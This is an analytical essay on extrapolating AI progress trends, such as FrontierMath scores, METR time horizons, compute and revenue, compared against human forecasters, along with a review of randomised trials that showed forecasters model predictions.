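If the starting score is 2%, the log-odds rose from −3.89 to −0.38 during 2025, a gain of 3.52. Nine more months at that rate would add 2.64 and bring the log-odds to 2.26, a score of about 91%. If the starting score is 24%, the log-odds rose by only 0.78 during 2025, and the same calculation gives about 55%.

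| Score at the end of 2024 | Straight line | Logistic, ceiling 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (before o3) | 70% | 91% |
| 24% (after o3) | 53% | 55% |

These fits are for illustration only. Any curve with two free parameters can pass exactly through two points, so the fit doesn't show whether the curve is right or how far scores usually stray from it. But the table does show that a chart-maker could have defended any figure from 53% to 91%, and that the decision about o3 mattered more than the shape of the curve.

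Todd reports that the actual score had reached 94% by September 2026, which appears to favor the steepest extrapolation. However, the scores are not fully comparable, because OpenAI measured the 24% itself, while Epoch AI measured the 40.7%. Epoch AI's best result for o3 was about 18.7%. Using that as the end-of-2024 score raises the logistic forecast from 55% to 61% and the straight-line forecast from 53% to 57%.

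The test also changed. In May 2026 Epoch AI posted a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), Epoch AI released a version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the audit raised scores but left the models in broadly the same order. Todd's September figure presumably comes from the corrected test. If so, some of the rise from 40.7% to 94% came from corrections to the problems.

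Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the old version of the benchmark. This like-for-like score falls between the two logistic curves, which stood at 45% and 62% at the end of March, so it gives much weaker support to the steep one.

The faulty problems would also have lowered the highest possible score, to about 67% if a third of the original questions had no attainable answer. With that ceiling, a logistic curve starting at 2% gives 65% for September 2026 instead of 91%. Nobody drawing the chart in January could have used the scores to choose between the two curves, because both pass through the same two points.

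### From a line to a probability

To turn a line into a range or a set of probabilities, the chart-maker has to estimate how wrong the line could be.

Part of the error is scatter, because actual values fall above and below even a well-chosen curve. AI companies release models irregularly, and some are much better than the one before. Redwood Research's essay describes Claude Opus 4.5 as significantly above expectations and Opus 4.6 as above them again. Measurement error adds to the scatter. In a March analysis, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at 12 hours using all its tasks and 7 hours 11 minutes using only the private ones. It found that task selection often makes an estimate uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Someone who extends an exponential from the latest record carries that whole error forward, so doubling the starting value doubles the forecast.

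The growth rate is uncertain too, even if the curve is right. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days. At those rates, a starting value of exactly 5 hours would grow to between 24 and 53 hours after one year, and to between 116 and 566 hours after two. The range widens because the error in the rate compounds. A logistic curve also has an uncertain ceiling.

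A simulation can include both kinds of error. The chart-maker randomly picks a plausible starting value and growth rate, extends the curve, adds some scatter, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 80% of the results is an 80% interval, and the share above a threshold is the probability of passing it. If the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the chart-maker can skip the simulation and calculate that probability from the central forecast and its interval. For example, a central forecast of 40 hours with an 80% interval from 20 to 80 gives about a 23% chance of exceeding 60 hours.

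All of this assumes that the curve has the right shape. Growth may slow because inputs run short, or speed up because AI systems take over more of the research, and an interval calculated from one curve does not allow for either. Displayed intervals usually omit this error, and sometimes others too. The 80% band on Lifland and Jurkovic's RE-Bench graph covered only uncertainty about the ceiling, and they warned readers not to take it as their actual degree of belief. Readers of a question page could easily miss such a warning. A main contributor to the time-horizon paper, writing for METR (2026), thinks that many people already overstate the precision of the measurements, before anyone extrapolates from them.

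One remedy is to run the simulation with several curves, as Lifland and Jurkovic did for time horizons, and weight them by how likely each seems. Another is to widen the resulting distribution by hand. In an August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead's model gave a 70% chance that AI would fully automate coding by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for unknown problems with the model. In the time-horizon example, widening the 80% interval from a factor of two either side of 40 hours to a factor of three raises the chance of exceeding 60 hours from 23% to 32%. No formula determines how much to widen the interval, so the probability would depend partly on someone's judgement, even if it looked like a calculation.

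### Computing power

Unlike a benchmark score, which can't exceed 100%, computing power has no fixed maximum. Its growth depends on how much companies can spend, how many chips factories can make and how much electricity is available.

The simplest projection is again an exponential. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists an Epoch AI finding that global AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months. At that pace, capacity would be 3.3 times as large after one year, 11 times after two and 380 times after five.

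Splitting the trend into parts shows what would have to be true for it to continue. Capacity grows because companies spend more and because each dollar buys more computing. Suppose, for illustration, that computing per dollar improves by 40% a year. Spending would then have to grow 2.3-fold a year to keep capacity on trend. Over five years, it would grow about 70-fold, which would turn $100 billion a year into $7 trillion. If computing per watt also improved by 40% a year, electricity use would have to grow about 70-fold as well.

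AI companies can expand computing only as fast as their scarcest input allows. If they have money for 10 million chips, factories can make 8 million and there is power for 6 million, only 6 million can run, and a larger budget won't raise that number until someone builds more power supply. A forecaster who extended the trend in spending would overestimate how many chips can run. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) lists chip production, investment, energy and the supply of skilled staff as limits that could slow the growth of inputs in the near future. Because that could in turn slow the growth of time horizons, the model forecasts AI's abilities from computing and research effort instead of from the date alone.

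Investors or customers ultimately have to pay for the chips, and the modellers also considered a simpler method, separate from their model, that extrapolates revenue alone. Leading AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year, and this revenue was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, close to the output of the whole world economy, around the end of 2031. The modellers concede that this extrapolation is somewhat silly, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off, but they give it some weight in their overall judgement because AI could in principle do any kind of work. By August 2026 they had also built revenue into the model, with growth set below the past trend. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but they expected growth to slow soon and used a rate of five- to sevenfold.

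Limits can also be further away than a forecaster thinks. The August update still used input projections from the previous December, and Halstead's expectations for AI companies' capital spending had risen since then. A platform that builds such limits into its trend line would have to revise them whenever companies announce new spending, chip factories or power supplies. It would also need different projections for different compute questions. Companies divide their chips between training new models, running experiments and serving customers, so world capacity could double on schedule while the largest training run barely grew.

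## Would trend extrapolations have beaten the forecasters?

The Forecasting Research Institute scored participants in the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity against two simple algorithms. One assumed no change from the present, and the other extended the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts beat neither. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than the 0.18 standard deviations that separated the most accurate group of participants from the least. Even then, there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, and no evidence that it beat the trend extrapolation.

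This result pools all 38 resolved questions, only four of which were about AI's performance on tests. The institute thinks the algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, and others concerned slow-moving quantities, whose trends continued.

Over short periods, scoring forecasts of unlikely events tends to favour a no-change rule. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance to each of ten events and none occurs. The forecaster's Brier scores add up to 0.025, while a rule that always answers 0% gets a perfect 0. If one of the ten does occur, the forecaster's total is 0.925 and the rule's is 1. The forecaster scores better in the long run if 5% was right, but there may be no such event in a few years of questions. The superforecasters thought an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad was unlikely, but it happened. Their forecast of 2.3% would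 get a Brier score of 0.95, and the no-change rule would get 1, the worst possible.

The climate questions probably helped the simple rules too. Both groups overestimated progress on hydrogen and carbon capture, which a no-change rule can't do because it predicts no progress.

The institute's summary describes the trend rule only as an extrapolation of the current trend, without specifying the fitting window or type of curve. Those choices matter a lot on AI questions. For METR's time horizons, changing the fitting window alone can move a one-year forecast from 18 hours to 86 hours.

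### A rough test on AI questions

AI Digest's 2025 survey allows a test of the no-change rule on AI questions, because Epoch AI gives the latest value of each quantity alongside the median forecast and the outcome. The table uses the scores from after OpenAI's o3 announcement, a choice that favours the no-change rule.

| Quantity | Error if nothing had changed | Error of the median forecast |
|---|---|---|
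| RE-Bench | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| FrontierMath | 16.7 points | 0.7 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 9.2 points | 7.1 points |
| OSWorld | 48.1 points | 12.6 points |
| Cybench | 47 points | 20 points |
| Combined AI company revenue | $25.7 billion | $14.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top problem | 0.2 points | 1.4 points |

The forecasters beat a "no change" forecast on all five benchmarks and on revenue, but did much worse than it on public concern. "No change" was hard to beat in 2022, but that result doesn't carry over to AI benchmarks.

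A trend rule is harder to test this way because some of the benchmarks were too new to have much past data. RE-Bench provides some indirect evidence. Epoch AI read respondents' reasons and found that those who forecast between 0.9 and 1.2 relied more on past rates of improvement. Those who forecast above 1.2 tended to argue that AI companies would optimise heavily for such tasks, and those below 0.9 gave little reasoning. The outcome was 1.13, within the range the extrapolators favoured. But few respondents explained their forecasts, and different extrapolations gave different answers, so a platform that chose one trend line could have shown forecasters any value in that range.

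Many people extrapolated revenue by doubling or tripling the figure they were shown, and their forecasts were still far too low. Extending each company's revenue separately might have worked better, because a small company that is growing very fast barely affects a combined trend until it becomes large. At the end of 2024, OpenAI was earning about $5.5 billion a year and Anthropic about $0.9 billion. If OpenAI had tripled and Anthropic had grown tenfold, as it did for several years, the total would have been $25.5 billion, much closer to the actual $30.4 billion.

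### Spending and algorithmic progress

Participants in the 2022 tournament expected spending on the largest training runs to grow much more slowly than Epoch AI's extrapolations implied. This gap is weaker evidence against the participants than it seems, because their growth rates are calculated from their forecasts for 2024 and 2050, and anyone forecasting 2050 had to expect the fastest growth to end before then. If the largest run cost $60 million in 2024 and spending grew at 91.4% a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the largest run in 2050 would cost about $1,300 trillion, or about 13 times the world's annual economic output. At 34% a year, the bottom of the range, it would cost about $120 billion.

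The forecasts for 2024 are a fairer test. The median superforecaster expected the computing for the largest AI experiment by the end of that year to cost $35 million, and the median expert expected $60 million. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* cites an estimate that training GPT-4 cost $50 million in August 2022, two months before the tournament closed. If that is right, the superforecasters' figure was already too low when they gave it. Extrapolating from $50 million at Epoch AI's growth rates gives $99 million to $227 million by the end of 2024.

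But someone extrapolating the trend in October 2022 could not have started from $50 million, because OpenAI had not released GPT-4 and outsiders did not know what it was spending. One team in the tournament thought the largest training runs had stayed at around $10 million for several years. Applying the same growth rates to $10 million gives roughly $20 million to $45 million, which is no better than the superforecasters' answer. Most of the later extrapolation's advantage came from its newer starting value.

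The participants also had a reason to distrust spending trends. Hadshar, who wrote the comparison with the Forecasting Research Institute, quotes a team that checked an older trend, discussed by AI Impacts, against companies' later spending. On that trend, the largest experiment of 2021 would have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion, but GPT-3 had cost $4.6 million. The trend would have reached $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the total budgets of the biggest companies. AI Impacts had warned that it could last only a few more years. Spending flattened far below the trend line, then rose sharply again around the time that forecasters had learned to discount the trend.

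On algorithmic progress, the tournament asked how much more efficiently developers could train an image classifier than in 2012, when AlexNet set the standard. The record was a 44-fold improvement, reached in seven years. One team extended this trend to 382-fold by the end of 2024 and 9,768-fold by 2030. Forecasters who extrapolated this way gave estimates above the median, so the typical participant had probably considered the trend and expected it to slow. Some doubted that anyone would keep measuring progress, in which case the recorded value could stay at 44 however much the technology improved. The record was last updated in May 2019, and a team found that OpenAI's public leaderboard had received no new entries.

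Later evidence suggests that the participants underestimated efficiency gains. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) found that the cost of a given level of AI performance on five benchmarks had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. That rate is far above the efficiency gains that participants' answers implied, and also above Epoch AI's range. But the measures differ, because cheaper chips and price cuts also reduce the cost of using a model without making training methods more efficient.

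### When growth speeds up

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra started from a trend and adjusted it in the right direction, but not by enough. The longest 50% time horizon was then about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of around 15 hours and an 80th of around 40.

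Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The long-run trend would have reached about 6.5 hours by then, but METR estimated the new model's time horizon at about 12 hours. In a March post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

The 12-hour estimate is weak evidence by itself, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra relied more on the results for individual tasks. METR had 19 software tasks that would take a person over eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With ten months left, Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI would fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December.

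A different trend line would have avoided much of this error. On METR's fit to models from 2024 onwards, a five-hour time horizon grows to 86 hours after a year, not far from Cotra's revised guess. Restarting the slow trend from the newest record, 12 hours in February, also reduces the error, giving about 35 hours by December.

Cotra's original forecast may never get a precise score. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that AI abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved. Cotra also doubts that the time horizon will stay meaningful. Several people can't usefully share fixing one small bug, but they can divide up a month-long project. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks and split larger projects into pieces of that size, their measured horizon might rise sharply without much change in what they can do on a single piece.

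Pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text before developers give it further training, broke from its trend more sharply. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of this measure. Using figures for 13 models, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Someone who had extended the earlier line would have missed about six-sevenths of the later improvement. However, OpenAI had kept the series private, so outsiders had no chance to forecast it, and this is not an example of people beating a trend.

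The faster rate might not last either. In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the old trend line was too flat because it included the stall, and the new one is too steep because the backlog will run out. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* similarly argues that the growth of reinforcement learning is a one-time effect that moves the long-run trend in METR's series forward by less than a year.

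A one-time jump in progress would make a trend display much less inaccurate than a lasting change of pace would. If time horizons double every seven months, a jump of one year's progress multiplies them by 3.3. A line fitted before the jump would stay too low by that factor until someone refitted its starting point. If the growth rate itself has changed, the error keeps growing until someone changes the slope.

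A break in one series also doesn't mean that every series has broken. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) covers a METR note from December on why OpenAI's loss figures depart from their trend while two broad indices of AI capability, ECI and MCI, do not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output. Loss also leaves out the later stage of reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, so it misses part of what makes models score well on tests.

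The indices haven't been entirely steady. METR also assessed progress at Anthropic, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports its central finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. That is still a much smaller change than the sevenfold one in OpenAI's loss. A forecaster who multiplied every other growth rate by seven because of the loss figures would almost certainly overestimate them.

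### When growth slows down

AI Digest's respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, with a median forecast of 88% against a result of 80.9%. Some argued that the benchmark suited the new reasoning models, or that AI companies worked especially hard to raise their scores on it. Others noted that the score was already 72% and that benchmarks usually saturate quickly once scores reach the "steep part of the s-curve".

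The phrase refers to the middle of a logistic curve, where scores rise fastest. Respondents who reasoned this way expected the score to reach its ceiling of around 90% within the year.

However, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 90% is steepest at 45%. At 72% its slope has already fallen to about two-thirds of the maximum, and at 80% to about two-fifths. The starting score also came from an unusually large jump. OpenAI's o3 had just raised the record by 17 points in one announcement, and the record rose only nine points over the following year.

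Epoch AI thinks the respondents' arguments are broadly right and is slightly puzzled that scores didn't get closer to 90%. It suggests that the difference may be due to chance and doesn't think forecasters as a group should change much in response. This was a single miss of seven points, a third the size of the miss on Cybench, which was in the other direction. But if a platform had displayed a logistic curve fitted to the months around o3, every forecaster would have had the same reason to overshoot.

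Progress on some other tests has been steady when forecasters might have expected it to accelerate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models on three of four measures. A single straight line best fitted the fourth, an index based on WeirdML V2. That benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. A platform that steepened all its trend lines after seeing the other three measures would have predicted too much progress on the WeirdML index.

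### Which trends end up on a chart

Another objection to judging extrapolation by the well-known AI trends is that people notice and chart them because they continued. Suppose there are 40 series, and each has a 50% chance of staying on trend each year. After three years, about five will have stayed on trend every year. Writers chart those five, and their record looks perfect, but each still has a 50% chance of leaving the trend the next year. People forget the other 35, much as few now cite the spending trend that failed by 2021 or the image-classifier record that stopped at 44.

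In hindsight, *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* argues that METR's time-horizon trend pointed to the Olympiad gold medal of July 2025. But METR published that trend only in March 2025, so superforecasters could not have consulted it in 2022. Even in 2025, the trend fit the result only loosely. One difficulty raised in the discussion is that reliable success would have needed two more doublings, or six months, because a model's 50% horizon is about four times its 80% horizon, and there had been time for only about two-thirds of a doubling.

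The objection is much weaker for results that came in after a trend was published. Time horizons have grown at least as fast since March 2025 as METR's original trend line implied, and nobody could have selected the series for growth that hadn't happened yet. A platform could test its own trend lines the same way, by saving each one on the day a question opens and scoring it later. They would probably do worse on average than the famous examples, because showing trend lines on every AI question would mean including many obscure series that nobody had picked for their regularity.

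### Where a trend is the better starting point

An extrapolation is probably a better starting point than unaided judgement when the question closes within about a year and the series has several past records from the same test and is still well below its ceiling. Time horizons and new benchmarks such as RE-Bench meet these conditions. People's forecasts on such questions have tended to be too low. When the trend was wrong, it was often too low as well, so ignoring it would usually have made the error worse. This evidence comes from a handful of cases rather than a proper comparison across AI questions.

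The length of the forecast matters because uncertainty about growth compounds. If a five-hour horizon doubles every six months, it reaches 5.6 hours after one month, 7.1 after three and 20 after a year. If it doubles every three months, it reaches 6.3, 10 and 80 hours. Over a month or two, the timing of the next model release matters more than the choice between those rates, and a forecaster with news of a coming release could easily beat the extrapolation. Beyond two or three years, the extrapolation is mainly useful for working out what continued growth would require, as with the $1,300 trillion training run.

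For a benchmark near its ceiling, the current score and a good estimate of the highest possible score already limit the answer to a narrow range, so a fitted curve adds little. For public opinion, the latest value is a better starting point than a story about how AI will change it. For a rare event with no past data series, such as a first gold medal, forecasters need a base rate or a related measure of ability, and they have to judge how it relates to the event.

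## What happened when forecasting tournaments showed people model forecasts?

Even an accurate extrapolation improves a tournament only if forecasters use it well. The best evidence on whether they do comes from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition (HFC), which ran randomised trials in 2018 and 2019. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, set up the competition to find ways of combining human and machine forecasts. The questions covered subjects such as exchange rates, oil production and deaths in armed conflicts, not AI.

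In the first trial, people who saw a history chart did slightly better than people who saw nothing extra, and people who saw both the chart and a model forecast did slightly worse. In the second trial, model forecasts seemed to help skilled forecasters but not average ones. These effects are small, and both trials had flaws that could have produced them.

### The 2018 trial

Several research teams competed in the HFC, and the published results on displays come from one, which built a platform called SAGE. Beger and Ward (2018) analysed its first trial in *Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition*. SAGE assigned forecasters to three groups. The control group saw only the question and the tools for entering probabilities, the chart group also saw a history chart where one existed, and the model group saw the chart and a model forecast.

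In *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020), the model forecast appeared as a green line that continued the history chart into the future, with a shaded 95% interval around it. Nothing on the page urged people to use the forecast. The platform based the answer options on past values, so even the control group could see roughly what range to expect.

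The forecasts came from ARIMA, a standard family of models that predict a series from its past values and past forecast errors. Software chose the settings for each series because the rules did not allow manual tuning. If a price wanders without a clear trend, an ARIMA model usually predicts something close to the latest value, so it is more conservative than an exponential curve fitted to AI records.

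Beger and Ward analysed 156 questions. There was a chart and a model forecast for 49 of them, a chart alone for six, and no usable data for the other 101. They used the doubled version of the Brier score, on which answering 50% to a yes-or-no question earns 0.5. The unpaid volunteers' average scores were as follows (lower is better):

| Questions | Control group | Chart group | Model group |
|---|---|---|---|
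| Chart and model available (49) | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Only a chart available (6) | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Neither available (101) | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

On the 49 questions with both a chart and a model forecast, the chart seems to have helped, but the model forecast seems to have more than cancelled the benefit. The model's forecasts were a poor guide for these volunteers, since they scored 0.39. Beger and Ward also ran a regression on nearly 47,000 human forecasts, including those of paid workers, and found that seeing a chart helped slightly and seeing a model forecast hurt slightly. But the displays, the type of question and whether the forecaster was a volunteer together explained only about 1% of the variation in scores, far less than differences between individual people and questions did.

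### Why the 2018 result is weak evidence

On the 101 questions without data, all three groups saw the same page. The chart group still beat the control group by 0.05, the same lead it had on the questions where it saw charts. The model group did worse than the control group by 0.07 on the questions without data, and by 0.04 on those where it saw model forecasts. If we subtract the differences that existed without any display, the charts had no effect and the model forecasts helped a little. This subtraction is crude, because the two sets of questions differed and people chose which ones to answer. But it shows that the scores of 0.28, 0.23 and 0.32 are, on their own, weak evidence of how the displays affected accuracy.

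The regression has the same weakness. It includes whether someone saw a chart or a model forecast but not which group they were in, so if the chart group had better forecasters, their advantage would look like an effect of the charts. On the six questions with only a chart, both groups saw identical pages, yet the chart group scored 0.42 and the model group 0.59. This suggests the chart group did have better forecasters, though the averages come from only 57 and 73 forecasts.

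Beger and Ward consider whether seeing charts on some questions reminds people to think about past values on questions without them, but they give reasons for doubt. The model group also saw charts, yet it did worse than the control group on questions without data. Within the chart group, people who had made only a few forecasts, and so had seen far fewer charts, did as well on those questions as people who had made many. Beger and Ward leave the chart group's success unexplained. I think the most likely cause is chance differences in who joined each group, since few volunteers were active.

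Too few volunteers were taking part, so in May the organisers brought in workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for money, and put them in the control and model groups but not in the chart group. The paid workers did worse, averaging 0.43 across all questions against 0.32 for volunteers, so comparing whole groups puts the chart group ahead partly because it had no paid workers.

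Comparing paid workers only with one another avoids that problem, and it shows that the display made almost no difference. On questions that had a chart and a model forecast, paid workers who didn't see them scored 0.39 and those who did scored 0.38. On questions with no data, both groups scored 0.45. The first comparison includes more than 11,000 forecasts, far more than the volunteers made, and gives no sign that model forecasts do harm.

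Some of the displayed data were also wrong. One question asked how much oil Iraq would produce in May 2018. The official figures were in PDF reports that the software could not easily read, so the team substituted another source, which put Iraq's production in the wrong answer category. The chart group saw this misleading chart and still did best, scoring 0.07, while the model group scored 0.45. The chart group made only five forecasts on this question, but a wrong chart can hardly explain its success. Software faults and late updates affected other questions too, and Beger and Ward could not fully reconstruct what each person had seen.

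If the model group did badly because it followed bad forecasts, it should have done well when the forecasts were good. Beger and Ward found that on ten questions where the model beat every human group, volunteers who saw its forecast scored 24% worse than the average across groups, while the control group scored 13% better. The control figure comes from only eight people.

A rough calculation also suggests that following the model can't explain most of the gap between the groups. Abeliuk and colleagues estimate that the average model weight was about 14%. With squared errors, a mixture of two forecasts never scores worse than the same mixture of their scores. If the chart group had given 14% of the weight to a model that scored 0.39, its score would have risen from 0.23 to at most

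0.86 × 0.23 + 0.14 × 0.39 = 0.25.

The model group scored 0.32, so following the model would account for at most about a quarter of the gap, unless people relied on it much more when its forecasts were least accurate.

### The 2019 trial

The second trial was larger and tested more kinds of display. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) reports on 398 questions that ran between April and November 2019. Of these, 177 had a history chart and an ARIMA forecast. This time all 547 participants on SAGE were paid workers, who received $20 for a weekly session of at least five forecasts and could win small prizes for accuracy.

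The team randomly assigned 190 people to see history charts, 158 to see charts with model forecasts, and the remaining 199 to see an adjustable version of those forecasts. People in the last group could choose the type of model and the range of past data, or change the forecast's centre and spread and have the platform convert the result into probabilities. Psychologists have found that many people distrust algorithms, especially after seeing them make mistakes. The adjustable version tested a related finding, that people accept an algorithm's advice more readily if they can alter it.

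Every group on SAGE had data. For a comparison without data, the HFC's evaluators ran a separate platform where 538 people from the same recruitment pool saw neither charts nor model forecasts.

Benjamin and colleagues standardised the scores so that hard and easy questions would count equally. Zero is the average score on a question, one unit is a standard deviation, and lower is better.

| Group | Mean | Median | 25th percentile |
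|---|---|---|---|
| Control, on the other platform | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| Charts | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| Charts and model forecasts | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
| Adjustable models | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

People who saw model forecasts did better on average than people who saw only charts, but by just 0.012 standard deviations, or 0.049 with the adjustable version. The control group, which saw nothing extra, had a better mean and median than all three of these groups. The two groups with model forecasts were ahead of the control group only among the best scores, at the 25th percentile.

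Benjamin and colleagues conclude that model forecasts help skilled forecasters but not average ones. The benefit was clearest on questions with charts, where skilled forecasters who saw model forecasts scored −0.618, against −0.545 for those in the control group.

The 25th percentile is an imperfect measure of skill, though, because people can also get very good scores by being bold and lucky. The group with charts and model forecasts had the widest spread of scores, with a standard deviation of 1.14, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 in the other groups. If model forecasts made people more confident, more people would get very good or very bad scores, and the 25th percentile could improve without anyone using the forecasts skilfully.

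Abeliuk and colleagues measured skill more cleanly in their study of unpaid volunteers, ranking people by their accuracy on 126 separate questions that had no charts or model forecasts. The more skilled half relied more on the model on questions where it was outperforming people, while the other half's reliance barely differed between questions. This supports the skill explanation better, but a difference in how people used the model need not produce a large difference in accuracy.

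The effect on aggregate forecasts looks more encouraging. The combined forecasts of people who had seen the model's prediction had a 6% better Brier score than those of people who had not. This is the most relevant finding for tournaments, since most platforms publish a crowd forecast. However, the system used models at several stages, including the final combination, and the gain from any single stage was not statistically significant. The true effect of showing people the prediction could be zero, or somewhat larger than 6%.

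The complete SAGE system beat the best human-only method by a wider margin, 0.307 to 0.340, but little of that lead can be confidently credited to showing people model forecasts. SAGE's best method pooled forecasts from 1,085 people across both platforms, while the human-only method used forecasts from 538. The team later estimated that its way of combining human forecasts would have produced 31% of the lead using the control group's forecasts alone. Adding SAGE's own forecasters raised the estimate to 97%. About two-thirds of those forecasters had access to model forecasts, which may have helped, but doubling the crowd would probably have helped anyway.

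The separate control platform also makes it hard to judge the effect of charts. In 2018 volunteers with charts beat volunteers with nothing extra, but in 2019 paid workers with charts did worse than the control group. Charts might have hurt the paid workers, or something else about SAGE might have. A control group on the same platform would have separated these explanations.

### Training worked, and people ignored the optional tools

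People who could adjust the models rarely did. Their group had the best mean score of the three on SAGE, but it did not do well on the questions with charts, which were the only ones with a time-series model to adjust. Its advantage therefore came from questions without the special features, much as the chart group's had in 2018.

The low use still suggests that if a platform puts its extrapolation behind a menu, many forecasters will never open it. These forecasters were working through at least five questions a week for a flat fee, so they earned nothing extra for time spent experimenting with a model. Enthusiasts in an AI tournament might explore the options more.

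Training had a much clearer effect. The team randomly assigned people to take a lesson of about 30 minutes or read popular articles about forecasting. The lesson used a cartoon story to teach probabilistic reasoning, how each model worked, and how to avoid trusting the models too much or too little. The trained forecasters were 0.56 standard deviations more accurate than the untrained ones. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained forecaster did better than about 71% of the untrained group. An animated version worked better than a static one.

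This 0.56 can't be compared directly with the 0.012 gap between the charts group and the group that also saw model forecasts. The 0.012 comes from standardised scores on individual questions, which vary more than people's averages do, so the same real improvement looks smaller. The lesson also covered probability, and better probabilistic reasoning would improve forecasts even without a model, so the result doesn't show that training people to use models is what helped.

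### Why the two trials may have differed

One likely reason is that the 2019 models did better relative to the people who saw them than the 2018 model had. In 2018 the model did worse than control volunteers on the same questions, scoring 0.39 to their 0.28 (lower is better). In 2019, on 153 questions, the ARIMA model and a blend of two simple methods both beat the average human forecast and came close to the best aggregate forecast from people who had seen only charts.

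The models and people also did well on different questions, with a correlation of only 0.3 between the performance of the blended model and that of the human aggregate. This matters because *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) shows that combining human and machine decisions can help most when the two are similarly accurate and tend to make different mistakes. The paper also cites a meta-analysis which found that people working with AI often do worse than the better of the two would alone, so the HFC's modest results are not unusual.

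The 2018 results suggest that a model adds information people lack when the historical data takes work to compile. The model beat volunteers on killings by Boko Haram (0.36 against 0.65) and hacking incidents (0.23 against 0.52), where compiling a history means counting individual events in a database. Most volunteers probably didn't do that. The volunteers beat the model on food prices (0.12 against 0.39), where anyone could look up the index and follow the news. This explanation is plausible but not established, because there were only two or three questions of each kind.

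Model quality can't fully explain the results, because the paid workers in 2018 were no more accurate than the model on the 49 questions and still gained almost nothing from seeing its forecasts. In 2019 a recruitment firm screened the workers for reliability, removed some for poor-quality answers during the trial, and kept the others returning every week. Some of them also received the training. My guess is that these changes left more people able to judge a model forecast, but neither trial varied model quality and forecaster skill independently.

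A more recent pilot fits the skill explanation. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) compared forecasts by people working with an AI model to prices on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market. Most people either deferred to the model and matched its accuracy, or used it to confirm a guess they had already made and did worse than the model alone. A minority reasoned with it and matched or beat the market.

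Other research on AI help is more favourable. *Programming Prescience* (2026) cites work by Schoenegger and colleagues in which forecasts made with AI assistance matched and sometimes beat human forecasts. But an assistant that can discuss a question offers much more than a trend extrapolation, so its success is weak evidence about whether an extrapolation alone would help.

### Would the results carry over to AI questions?

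The strongest reason to expect a larger benefit on AI questions is that past errors on them mostly ran in one direction, so pooling forecasts could not cancel them. In that case, even a trend line less accurate than the crowd can help. Suppose a benchmark score will be 70, the crowd's median is 50, and the trend line predicts 95. The line is off by 25 points and the crowd by 20. If everyone gives the line 14% of the weight, as the volunteers in 2018 did on average, the median rises to about 56 and its error falls to 14. The 2018 finding that a mediocre model didn't help might therefore not hold for AI questions. But the line helps only if it is on the same side of the crowd's median as the true score. If it predicted 40, the median would fall to about 49. And in 2025 the median forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were already almost exactly right, so showing forecasters a trend line could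 have improved them very little.

Fast growth probably makes a model forecast more useful too. If a price has stayed near $70 for a year, someone looking at the chart can see roughly what an ARIMA model would predict. To extrapolate time horizons, they have to calculate the growth, and some forecasters get that arithmetic wrong. A history chart might still provide some of the benefit. Benjamin and colleagues cite laboratory research in which people forecast series with visible trends more accurately from graphs than from tables.

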